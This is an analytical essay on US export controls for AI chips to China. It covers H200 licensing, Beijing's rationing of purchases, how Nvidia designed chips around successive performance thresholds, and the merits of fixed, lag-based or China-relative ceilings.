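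Over the summer, Chinese officials settled on rationing US chips. CNA cites a July report that they had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. The US had allowed the ten companies to buy about 750,000 in total, so Beijing's limit was much tighter.

The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

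| Period | US policy | Chinese policy | Nvidia's sales to China of the H20 or licensed Hopper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | H20 free of licensing until April | purchases allowed | $4.6 billion |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | H20 licences granted | H20 discouraged, then banned | about $60 million |
| February to April 2026 | first H200 licences | approvals reported, no deliveries | none |
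| May to July 2026 | about ten companies cleared for H200s | limited purchases for training | under $0.9 billion |
| August to October 2026 | same | imports licensed case by case | $2.4 billion |

Nvidia said in its July filing that Chinese shipments of these chips made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, which was $89 billion for the quarter. It had taken a further $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and orders earlier in the year, and had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments". Revenue from the shipments rose to $2.4 billion the following quarter, about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue reported by Financial Express. Nvidia then stopped shipping, so that quarter remains the peak.

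Nvidia's licensed sales from February to October 2026 came to at most $3.3 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. That would be at most $5,500 per chip, whereas the unofficial price of an H200 server a year earlier works out to about $37,000 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

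Both Beijing and Washington contributed to the low sales. The State Department held up licences in February while it pressed for tighter conditions. One of Khaleej Times' sources said changes on the US side had partly prompted Beijing's guidance in the spring, though it was unclear what those changes were. The US also collects its 25% charge as a tariff, and Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of it on to customers. The charge therefore made the sales less attractive to Nvidia rather than to Chinese buyers, at a time when Nvidia was short of supply and could earn better margins elsewhere.

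Wang and Delach describe a debate inside China over whether to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Supporters say that computing power is now the main limit on Chinese AI, since the country has plenty of engineers and uses for the technology. Opponents fear dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off, surveillance or shutdown features in the chips, harm to domestic chipmakers, and lock-in to CUDA. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, carried an interview in July 2025 warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers. Opponents thus treat the first aim of the US policy, keeping Chinese developers on US platforms, as a reason to refuse the chips.

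Rationing lets Beijing partly satisfy both the companies that want US chips and China's own chipmakers. The companies get US chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while Huawei and its domestic rivals keep the inference market. In the displacement formula, Beijing chooses N and can keep it below the shortfall, so that imports add to China's computing power without taking sales from its chipmakers.

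Beijing banned the H20, which officials thought China could replace, but admitted some H200s, which China could not yet match. If it keeps choosing this way, the US chips most likely to reach Chinese developers will be those that most narrow the gap with American developers. A lower ceiling would preserve that gap but might result in no sales.

By October 2026, according to CNA, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had between them placed orders for over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which would cost more than $35 billion at list price. The cards are weaker than the H200, but they comply with the export rules and run CUDA. If Beijing allows them in, they could keep far more developers on a US platform than the H200 has, without the US raising the performance ceiling. But the orders may not be delivered, and Chinese regulators have already banned the RTX 6000D.

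### Leverage and visibility

If Chinese companies did come to depend on licensed US chips, the US government could threaten to cut off sales. It could also use the licensing process to learn who was buying the chips and for what.

A threat to stop sales has limited force because chips keep working after delivery. Cutting off supply would prevent a Chinese company from expanding its clusters and make repairs and technical support harder to get, but the company would keep its existing computing power. Carrying out the threat also makes it harder to use again. When the US halted H20 sales in April 2025, companies that had built their systems around the chip were suddenly left without new supply, and Chinese commentators now cite the episode as proof that Washington can withdraw access at any time. In December 2025, the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening of controls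 could not repair the lost trust.

China has leverage over Nvidia too. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the terms of an earlier merger approval. They reasoned that by following US export rules, Nvidia had offered Chinese customers degraded products and so discriminated against them. Nvidia warned investors that it could face fines or restrictions on its business in China.

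Chinese buyers were able to comment on the conditions meant to control them. The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed H200 licence conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, which suggested edits, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. A spokesperson said that agencies routinely discuss conditions with licence applicants and that the result had protected national security.

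Licensing does give the government a record of how many chips it has approved and for which buyers. This record allowed the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reveal that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing.

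The government knows much less about where chips go after it approves them. A Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. The approval process may not have been very thorough either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

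Better monitoring would help, but it makes the chips harder to sell. The Asia Society essay supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported chips to verify their location. Nvidia says earlier proposals like it led the Chinese government to question publicly whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers. The US also requires H200s to pass through American territory for inspection, where the government collects its 25%. This requirement has had a similar effect. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* describes Chinese worries that the chips could pick up hidden vulnerabilities on the way.

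The changes in US policy also affect what a buyer is willing to pay. On the previous section's rough figures for the H200 and Huawei's 910C, the H200 stops being worth buying once the risk premium passes about 39%:

15,832 × 1.2 / (1.14 × 12,000) ≈ 1.39

A premium of that size is plausible for a company that has seen US policy reverse repeatedly and is choosing a platform to build on for the next five years. When the US restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

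Congress may tighten the rules further. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He described the committee as united on this across party lines. A Chinese company that builds on H200s today has to allow for the possibility that it can't buy the chip's successor, however high the present ceiling is.

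## Which properties of a chip the ceiling should limit

The US has often changed its chip rules, partly because manufacturers design chips around them. Different kinds of AI work depend on different properties of a chip. When a rule limits one property, a manufacturer can reduce it, keep the others high, and legally sell a chip that does much of the same work. Nvidia did this after the rules of 2022 and 2023, and each time BIS later rewrote its tests.

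### How Nvidia designed around the rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its computing speed reached 4,800 on the scale that BIS later named TPP and its interconnect carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, shows that the interconnect figure excluded traffic to volatile memory. The rule therefore put no limit on memory bandwidth. The A100, Nvidia's best chip before the H100, met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect of 600 gigabytes per second.

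Nvidia needed to lower only one of the two numbers, and it chose interconnect speed. It sold China the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe these chips as basically identical to the A100 and H100 apart from slower interconnects and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use. CSIS gives their interconnect speeds as 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, respectively. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit.

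BIS had expected slow links to stop Chinese developers from training large models on thousands of chips. DeepSeek showed that a skilled team could work around them. It set aside 15% of each H800's processor blocks for moving data. Even if the export rule caused that whole loss, DeepSeek still had 85% of a chip that BIS had meant to keep out of China. CSIS also warns that manufacturers could evade a limit on interconnect speed more crudely, by understating the speed or letting the buyer change it after the sale.

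In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the interconnect test. That left TPP, which a manufacturer could get around by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and four of them would match an H100's TPP. Dividing the chip would not change its performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The H100 has 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19, and each smaller chip would have the same density.

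BIS added performance density to block this workaround. The strictest tier of the 2023 rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, slightly less than the A100's density of about 6.0. A designer would now have to split an H100 into ten pieces to avoid that tier, and linking that many small chips is slow and expensive.

But a manufacturer can also lower a chip's density by using more silicon than its speed requires. The market-research firm TrendForce predicted that chipmakers would respond to the 2023 rule with larger dies or lower speeds, Evertiq reported. Nvidia did both with the H20, using a full-size die and disabling most of its computing power, which gave the chip a density of about 2.9. The H20's TPP is close to the highest that a single die could offer without a licence. The density limit halves at a TPP of 2,400, so a slightly faster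 chip would have needed 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, more than fits on one die.

The 2023 rule still did not limit memory, so Nvidia could equip the H20 with 96 gigabytes of it, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Nvidia could also give the chip enough memory bandwidth to beat the H100 at generating text for a single user. In 2024, BIS banned sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China but exempted memory that came in the same package as a processor, so Chinese companies could still get it by buying H20s.

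Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But Nvidia sold the H20 until the US government required a licence for it in April 2025.

The January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, and BIS presumes denial for a chip that reaches either limit. A designer therefore has to keep both properties down. The 2022 controls applied only to chips that exceeded both of their limits, so reducing either property was enough to avoid them.

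The rule also makes it harder to export chips redesigned for China. For each product, the total TPP an exporter sends to China may be no more than half the total it has shipped to US customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identifies each product by its detailed specifications. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its quota is zero. Nvidia would first have to find American buyers for a cut-down chip. This condition is useful because BIS doesn't have to guess which property designers will exploit next.

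### Memory that the 2026 rule does not count

The rule's memory limit covers only DRAM, the ordinary working memory attached to a processor. Some chips rely instead on SRAM, which is faster but bulkier and is built into the processor. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip announced in March 2026, has 512 megabytes of SRAM and no high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026) gives its memory bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, 31 times the H200's. If the chip has no other DRAM attached, none of that bandwidth falls under the limit.

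The Groq 3 performs 1,230 trillion FP8 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 9,840. Nvidia would need a licence to sell it to China, but the chip is well under the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. However, the rule's summary restricts the new policy to chips that were on sale in January 2026, and the Groq 3 was not. That restriction does not appear in the list of certifications that exporters must provide, so it is unclear how strictly BIS would apply it.

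The Information reported in August 2026 that Nvidia planned to start shipping a version of the chip to China by the end of the year, with the silicon unchanged. Nvidia denied this, saying it had no sales of the chip in China and no China-specific version planned. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* (2026) points out that the denial did not address whether Chinese customers might get the standard version.

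The Groq 3's weakness is its small memory capacity. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits on a single H200 but would need 137 Groq 3 chips. According to The Information's sources, Nvidia had rewritten its software so that the Groq 3 could work alongside processors available in China. The other processor would handle the arithmetic-heavy first stage of each request, and the Groq 3 would generate the answer. Such a pair could perform well even if each chip were weak on one property, so limits on individual chips are poorly suited to systems that divide the work this way.

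### FP4, FP8 and the TPP scale

TPP can also overstate how useful a chip is, a problem that grows as chips gain new number formats. It counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation, which is fair if developers can do the same job with twice as many FP4 operations. If they can't use FP4 at all, a chip's extra FP4 speed raises its rating without making it more useful to them.

| Chip | FP8 speed (trillion operations per second) | FP4 speed | Rating from FP8 | Rating from FP4 | TPP |
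|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | none | 15,832 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |

The B200 and B300 are equally fast for a developer who trains in FP8, but the B300's TPP is 50% higher.

How misleading that is depends on how much developers use FP4. In December 2025, IFP found no leading developer using the extra FP4 speed for training. Even FP8 training was still at an early stage, and developers trained most models in 16-bit formats. OpenAI had used 4-bit numbers in its open model GPT-OSS, but did part of the arithmetic at higher precision, so the work had to run on the chip's slower FP8 circuits. Google and Anthropic trained on chips, their own or other companies', that didn't support 4-bit training. The most encouraging result for FP4 training came from Nvidia, which had trained a small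 model of 12 billion weights in its own FP4 format without much loss of quality.

Work on FP4 was further along for inference, where companies were trying to use FP4 arithmetic in the first stage of each request, which is limited by computing speed. In the second stage, when the model generates its answer, FP4 helps mainly by shrinking the weights, which benefits H200s too.

IFP cites research by Epoch AI showing that earlier number formats took three to four years to spread widely. Blackwell chips became common in 2025, so FP4 would become standard around 2028 or 2029 if it followed the same pattern. More developers probably use FP4 in late 2026 than IFP found a year earlier, but TPP probably still overstates Blackwell's advantage in training.

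The exaggeration also lets chipmakers get under the limit by redesigning chips. The B30A's TPP is above the January 2026 limit mainly because of FP4. If Nvidia slowed the chip's FP4 circuits to twice its FP8 speed, the normal ratio, its TPP would drop to between 18,000 and 20,000, depending on which version of the B300 it was based on. Its memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second is already low enough. The modified chip would meet both numerical limits and train in FP8 just as well as the original, so only the conditions on US sales could still block its export.

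The same problem affects the limit of 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule on remote access. A data centre could reach it with 222 B300s or with 757 H200s, which would provide 50% more FP8 computing speed. The rule therefore favours customers of older chips, at least until customers can make full use of FP4 on newer ones.

### What it costs to use more, slower chips

Nvidia's marketing suggests that holding China to the H200 would put it far behind. The company advertises 30 times the H200's inference performance for its GB200 system, which links 72 Blackwell chips. IFP found that most of this advantage came from the way Nvidia set up the comparison:

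- Nvidia ran the Blackwells in FP4 and the H200s in FP8. Comparing both in FP8 cuts the advantage by a factor of 2.
- The test used a large mixture-of-experts model giving very fast replies, which suits big groups of tightly linked chips. Linking the H200s equally well would cut the advantage by a further factor of 3.5.
- The comparison was per chip, and H200s are cheaper. IFP divides by another 2.5 to compare performance per dollar.

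Together, these corrections reduce the advantage to 30 / (2 × 3.5 × 2.5), or about 1.7.

The correction for links is the most doubtful. Nvidia once marketed equipment for joining 256 Hopper chips, but appears to have stopped selling it and now supports groups of only eight. IFP thinks Chinese engineers might manage larger groups with switches that the US does not control, and notes that Google joined 16 A100s in 2020, when the usual group was eight. If the Chinese engineers could not, Blackwell would keep a sixfold advantage per dollar on Nvidia's chosen test.

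At slower speeds, the advantage disappears even with groups of eight. Nvidia's own measurements at four tokens per second show a fivefold advantage per chip, but correcting for number format and price reduces it to parity. That speed would suit overnight batch jobs better than live conversation. The experts estimate an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times for large models at normal commercial speeds, which is between these extremes.

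IFP's price correction also seems to favor the H200 too much. In IFP's own cloud rental data, renting a B200 server costs only 1.6 times as much as renting an H200 server. With that ratio, Blackwell's advantage rises from 1.7 times to 2.7 times, and parity becomes a 1.6-times advantage. Blackwell is clearly better for inference, but by far less than 30 times.

Training is easier to analyse because it depends less on large groups of tightly linked chips. Compared with the premium of about 50% for matching a B300 training cluster with H200s, IFP put the premium for B30As at about 20%. A simplified version of IFP's method shows where the extra money goes. In a typical B300 cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. The cost of an equivalent cluster, relative to the B300's, is then:

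cost = 0.71 × n × p + 0.19 × n + 0.10 × n × e

Here n is the number of permitted chips needed to match one B300, p is the price of the permitted chip as a fraction of the B300's, and e is its power use as a fraction of the B300's. For the H200 in FP8, n is 2.25, p is 0.55 and e is 0.68. The B30A has half the B300's performance at half the price, so n is 2 and p is 0.5. Assuming that it also uses half the power:

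| Cluster | Servers | Networking | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 71 | 19 | 10 | 100 |
| B30A | 71 | 38 | 10 | 119 |
| H200, matching the B300 in FP8 | 87 | 43 | 15 | 145 |
| H200, matching the B300 in FP4 | 262 | 128 | 46 | 436 |

The totals are close to IFP's estimates. IFP's full model also includes the extra layers of switches that larger clusters need, which may explain why its figure for the H200 is slightly higher. Each H200 has less than half the FP8 speed of a B300, but the H200 cluster costs only about 50% more, and more than half of the extra cost is for networking.

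This is why a limit on each chip raises costs more than it limits capability. A Chinese company that spends $15 billion on H200s can train the same model as an American company that spends $10 billion on B300s. IFP assumed that Beijing would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies, which would cover the full extra cost of using H200s to match $30 billion worth of American clusters.

The premium grows quickly if the permitted chip is much slower. Matching one B300 for training in FP8 would take about 15 H20s, and on the same assumptions, the networking alone would cost nearly three times as much as the entire B300 cluster. So the 2023 rule made the H20 a very poor chip for training. But two H20s can match a B300 at generating text, which is limited by memory bandwidth.

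The last row of the table is the best argument for keeping TPP as it is. If American developers learn to train entirely in FP4, the H200 will become more than four times as expensive to use for the same result, without any change to the ceiling. IFP's estimate is closer to five times. A chip that looks only modestly worse today could become a large handicap, and TPP already reflects that possibility.

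### One score, separate limits or a limit on price

A composite score would combine several properties into one number. It appeals to regulators because they would have only one threshold to set and could give weight to every property that matters. A simple version compares a chip with the H200:

score = √((TPP / 15,832) × (memory bandwidth / 4.8))

The H200 scores 1. A chip exactly at both January 2026 limits would score 1.34, so 1.34 is a natural ceiling. The table compares this invented score with the two separate limits in the actual rule.

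| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Separate limits | Score | Composite limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | within | 0.35 | within |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | within | 1.00 | within |
| B30A | 30,000 | 4.0 | exceeds | 1.26 | within |
| B30A with slower FP4 | 20,000 | 4.0 | within | 1.03 | within |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8.0 | exceeds | 2.51 | exceeds |
| Groq 3, counting only DRAM | 9,840 | 0 | within | 0 | within |
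| Groq 3, counting SRAM | 9,840 | 150 | exceeds | 4.41 | exceeds |

The B30A would exceed the separate limits but pass the composite one, because its modest memory bandwidth offsets its high TPP. Any composite score allows this kind of offsetting. A manufacturer could offer one chip with very fast arithmetic and another with very fast memory, and a buyer could combine them for inference. Changing the weights would change which chips could pass this way, but some still would, since no set of weights suits both training and inference.

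A limit on performance per dollar would be closer to what matters for a large cluster. It would treat the B30A as equivalent to the B300, roughly as a buyer would. But Nvidia does not usually publish prices for its leading chips, and large customers negotiate their own, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as a major difficulty in their research. They estimate that the B300 offers 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar as the H200, which puts the H200 at 39% of the B300's level. IFP puts it at 70%, using FP8 speed and its own prices. A limit of 50% of the B300's level would allow the H200 on the first estimate and block it on the second.

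Nvidia could also comply by charging Chinese customers more, without changing the chip's capabilities, and Beijing could refund the difference. Without a refund, the higher price would undermine the aim of keeping developers on US platforms. Nvidia would have to raise the H200's price by 40% to cut its performance per dollar from 70% to 50% of the B300's. Based on the earlier rough figures for Huawei's best chip, the floor for a buyer with no worries about supply would then rise from 11,400 TPP to about 16,000. That is slightly above the H200's own rating, so Chinese companies would have little reason to buy it.

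Separate limits are harder to design around if exceeding any one of them is enough for refusal. Their main drawback is that they can cover chips that nobody meant to restrict. The 2023 density test covered Nvidia's L4, a small inference chip that SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* considered well below the level that even China hawks wanted to control. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that the thresholds also appeared to cover some general-purpose processors, including 13 of Intel's Xeon chips. CSET could not calculate the density of some products because it couldn't find the size of the silicon.

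Those mistakes are easier to correct than the gaps in a composite score, because BIS can exempt a harmless chip without loosening the limit for others. The current rule would be stronger if its memory limit counted SRAM and it capped FP8 speed separately from TPP. For example, a cap of 2,100 trillion FP8 operations per second would admit the H200 and exclude the B30A with slower FP4. It might also exclude AMD's MI325X, which the current rule names as acceptable. A cap on interconnect would do less to limit training, as the H800 showed, but could make large models harder to run at commercial speeds.

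## What the ceiling should be tied to

Whichever properties BIS limits, it needs a basis for setting the limits. Policymakers have proposed three reference points: a fixed level, the best US chip, and the best chip that China makes in volume. All three could give a similar ceiling in a particular year, but the ceilings would soon differ because US and Chinese chips improve at different rates.

### How each ceiling moves

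Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the American rate of improvement using the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released through 2025, mostly from Nvidia's documents. They fitted an exponential curve to each specification. Across all the chips, dense FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years (62% growth a year). When they kept only the best chip of each year, it doubled every 1.32 years.

Let U(t) be the performance of the best US chip after t years, D(t) that of the best Chinese chip available in volume, and L(t) the ceiling. On the 1.43-year trend:

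U(t) = U(0) × 2^(t / 1.43)

| Reference point | Ceiling L(t) | Gap between the best US chip and the ceiling, U(t) / L(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | L(0) | grows by 62% a year |
| Lag of k years behind the best US chip | U(t − k) | constant at 2^(k / 1.43) |
| Fraction f of the best US chip | f × U(t) | constant at 1 / f |
| China's best chip plus a margin a | (1 + a) × D(t) | grows if US chips improve faster than Chinese ones, shrinks if they improve more slowly |

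An 18-month lag makes the ratio of leading performance to the ceiling 2^(1.5 / 1.43), or 2.07 to 1. Allowing half the leading performance makes it 2 to 1. As long as the trend holds, the two policies are therefore almost the same, and either one raises China's ceiling by 62% a year.

The next table starts with a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300 and about 12,000 for the Ascend 910C. It assumes that Chinese chips improve by 30% a year, which is an invented figure, and that the US allows a 10% margin over them. The fixed level is the 21,000 TPP in the January 2026 rule. The brackets after each ceiling show the gap to the best US chip.

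| Year | Best US chip | Fixed level | 18-month lag | China's best plus 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 56,000 | 21,000 (2.7) | 27,000 (2.1) | 13,200 (4.2) |
| 2026 | 91,000 | 21,000 (4.3) | 44,000 (2.1) | 17,200 (5.3) |
| 2027 | 148,000 | 21,000 (7.0) | 71,000 (2.1) | 22,300 (6.6) |
| 2028 | 240,000 | 21,000 (11.4) | 116,000 (2.1) | 29,000 (8.3) |

The fixed level starts well above the ceiling based on Chinese chips and ends below it. By 2028, China's own best chip, at about 26,000, would also be above the fixed level. A ceiling based on the lag would let China buy a chip 2.3 times as powerful as its own in 2025 and 4.4 times as powerful in 2028.

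These projections depend on the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 170 devices of many kinds and found that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, which would make the gap from an 18-month lag only 1.6 to 1. "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive, implies growth of 138% a year and a gap of 3.7 to 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject that rate because it is based on comparing old chips running in FP16 with new ones running in FP4. They also doubt that their own rate will last, since some of the gains came from steps that Nvidia can't repeat indefinitely, such as cutting the number of bits or joining two dies into one chip. If progress slowed to half its past pace, the gap from an 18-month lag would shrink to 1.4 to 1, while a limit of half the leading performance would still give a gap of 2 to 1.

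### A fixed level

According to AI Frontiers, US policymakers before 2022 generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in key technologies. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the US would instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips. A fixed threshold suits this aim because the lead widens with every new US chip. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, had 3.3 times the threshold of 4,800 TPP, while its B200 had 7.5 times the threshold in 2024 and its B300 nearly 12 times in 2025.

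Six senators, three from each party, tried to lock in such a level with the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025). They introduced it on December 4, four days before President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. The bill would require the Commerce Department to deny every application to export an advanced data-centre chip to China and other adversary countries. It copies the existing limits on TPP and performance density and adds three more:

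- memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a combined total of 5,000 gigabytes per second for the two

A chip that reached any one of these limits could not be exported to China. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, just under the new limit. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* identified the H20 and the MI308 as the best chips Nvidia and AMD could still have sold to China.

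The Commerce Department could not change these numbers for 30 months. After that, a committee of government agencies would have to approve any change by majority vote. The department would then have to brief Congress at least 30 days before publishing the change, and explain how the resulting sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies, China's military and cyber capabilities, and the US advantage in computing. The bill's text is stricter than the description from the office of its lead sponsor, Senator Ricketts (2025), which said the executive branch could update the numbers as it sees fit after the 30 months.

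If the US frontier doubled every 1.43 years, it would advance by a factor of 3.4 over 30 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a gap of 23.6 to 1 in TPP, which would have grown to about 79 to 1 over that period if the H20 had remained the best chip on offer.

That would help preserve the gap but do little to keep Chinese developers on US platforms. The H20 has only a fifth of the 910C's TPP, so nobody would choose it for training. It has about 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, which makes it attractive for inference, but Beijing has already banned it.

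Critics argue that fixed levels push customers towards other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) is an opinion piece by a former congressman who voted for a 1998 measure that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building a supply chain without American parts, and advertised their satellites as free of US arms controls. The former congressman sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

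The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the satellite rules affected buyers worldwide, including many in friendly countries that had good alternatives. A ceiling for China gives a buyer in Germany no reason to avoid Nvidia. Huawei's growth in early 2026 also came while the US government was approving H200 sales, so a low US ceiling can't be its main cause.

Greg Allen of CSIS supported the SAFE Chips Act, arguing that the US cannot talk China out of ending its reliance on American technology. In Asia Financial's *US Lawmakers Move to Block Trump Easing China Chip Curbs*, he says the only choice is whether to sell China what it needs to make the break "fast and convenient". If he is right, a fixed ceiling gives up customers the US would lose anyway. Beijing's behaviour since then mostly supports his view, though it has let in some H200s, which shows that it is in no hurry to give up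 the chips it can't replace.

Another problem with a fixed level is that the government may change it, as Nvidia found with the H20 in April 2025. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) objected that restricting a chip built to comply with the rules went too far, and noted that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result. ITIF also called the H20 comparable to the H100, which is true of its memory but not its computing speed. Its complaint about predictability is still fair, because a company that spends a year designing a chip to fit a limit needs to know the limit will be there when the chip is ready. A limit written into law would give the company more assurance than one that BIS can replace overnight.

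### A lag behind the best US chip

The Trump administration has mostly described its policy as a lag. Officials said they would sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". ITIF similarly argued that the H200 decision did not give away the main US advantage, because Nvidia introduced the chip's Hopper design in 2022 and had since moved on to Blackwell, with Rubin due in 2026.

A lag has practical advantages. BIS can get release dates and specifications from public documents and needs no intelligence on Chinese factories. Nvidia can predict when each chip will become exportable. Because the permitted chip keeps improving, it is likely to stay ahead of Huawei's, which gives Chinese developers a reason to keep buying it.

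The versions of the policy are less alike than they sound, however. Lutnick's "fourth best" depends on how many products Nvidia sells. In mid-2025 its data-centre range included two Blackwell chips, the B100 and B200, and it was about to add a third, the B300. With all three on sale, the fourth-best level of performance would have been that of the H100 and H200, far above the H20 that Lutnick was defending. Nvidia could also raise the ceiling under such a rule by releasing several versions of its best chip.

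A lag measured in months is harder to manipulate, but the ceiling it sets moves in jumps. Suppose that BIS had allowed any chip at least 18 months old. The H100 and H200 would have been the best permitted chips at the end of 2025, when the gap to the B300 was 3.5 to 1. But Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B200 as a 2024 release, so it would have become exportable by the middle of 2026. The gap would then have fallen below 1.6 to 1 and stayed there until Nvidia began selling something better. The gap might average close to 2 to 1, but Chinese companies could do most of their buying when it was smallest.

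The gap also differs between chip properties. The best chips' memory bandwidth doubled only every 2.68 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, so an 18-month lag gives a gap of 1.5 to 1. China would fall less far behind in inference, which memory bandwidth usually limits, than in training. A ceiling of half the leading performance would keep the gap the same for every property if BIS applied the fraction to each one separately.

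Moolenaar made a more basic objection in his letter, arguing that the US would enable Chinese AI "to develop at a far greater speed" if it used its own technology as the bar. Under a lag, Chinese buyers benefit from every improvement Nvidia makes, even if Chinese chipmakers make no progress. AI Frontiers makes the same point about the H200, which has 32% more computing speed and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. Huawei's own forecasts show its chips improving more slowly than Nvidia's, so chips exported under a constant lag would pull further ahead of anything China can make.

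The lag would cost Chinese companies very little, though its defenders can reply that American companies would always have chips twice as good. On the earlier estimates, a training cluster built from half-speed B30As costs only about 20% more. The lag would have to be several years long to impose a serious cost. On the 1.43-year trend, a gap of 8 to 1 takes 4.3 years to develop, and a chip that old might not be good enough to compete with Huawei's.

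### The January 2026 rule

The rule that allowed H200 sales sets a fixed ceiling, although its wording suggests a lag. Its limits are 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule's summary that it covers only chips already on sale in the US on January 15, 2026.

BIS does not explain how it chose either number. Both are about a third higher than the H200's, probably to include AMD's MI325X, the other chip the bureau names as an example. Officials picked two US chips that were no longer the best on the market and set the limits just above them. But the rule has no formula for raising the limits as newer chips age. If BIS had written an 18-month lag into the rule, the B200 would have qualified by now. Instead, the B200 still exceeds both limits, and the gap between the ceiling and the best US chip grows every year.

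The rule also requires tests to confirm that the chips match their stated specifications. An independent laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the US. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US, must not be under the control of a company based in China or another restricted country, and may earn nothing from the sale except its testing fee. It does not have to test every chip, but can choose a representative sample from each batch. It must confirm that four figures are no higher than the exporter stated:

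- TPP
- memory bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- the capacity of the memory in the chip's package

Exporters must separately explain any change in a product's specifications since its launch. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for its clients until they find another.

CNAS counted the tests among the conditions it considered almost entirely unenforceable. That seems too harsh for the tests, since the chips are still on American soil and measuring them is much easier than finding out who uses them in China. A laboratory could catch a manufacturer that had understated a chip's speed, though it might miss a limit that the buyer could remove after delivery. The tests can't show where the chips end up. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the rule in its subtitle as tough guidelines with weak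 enforcement.

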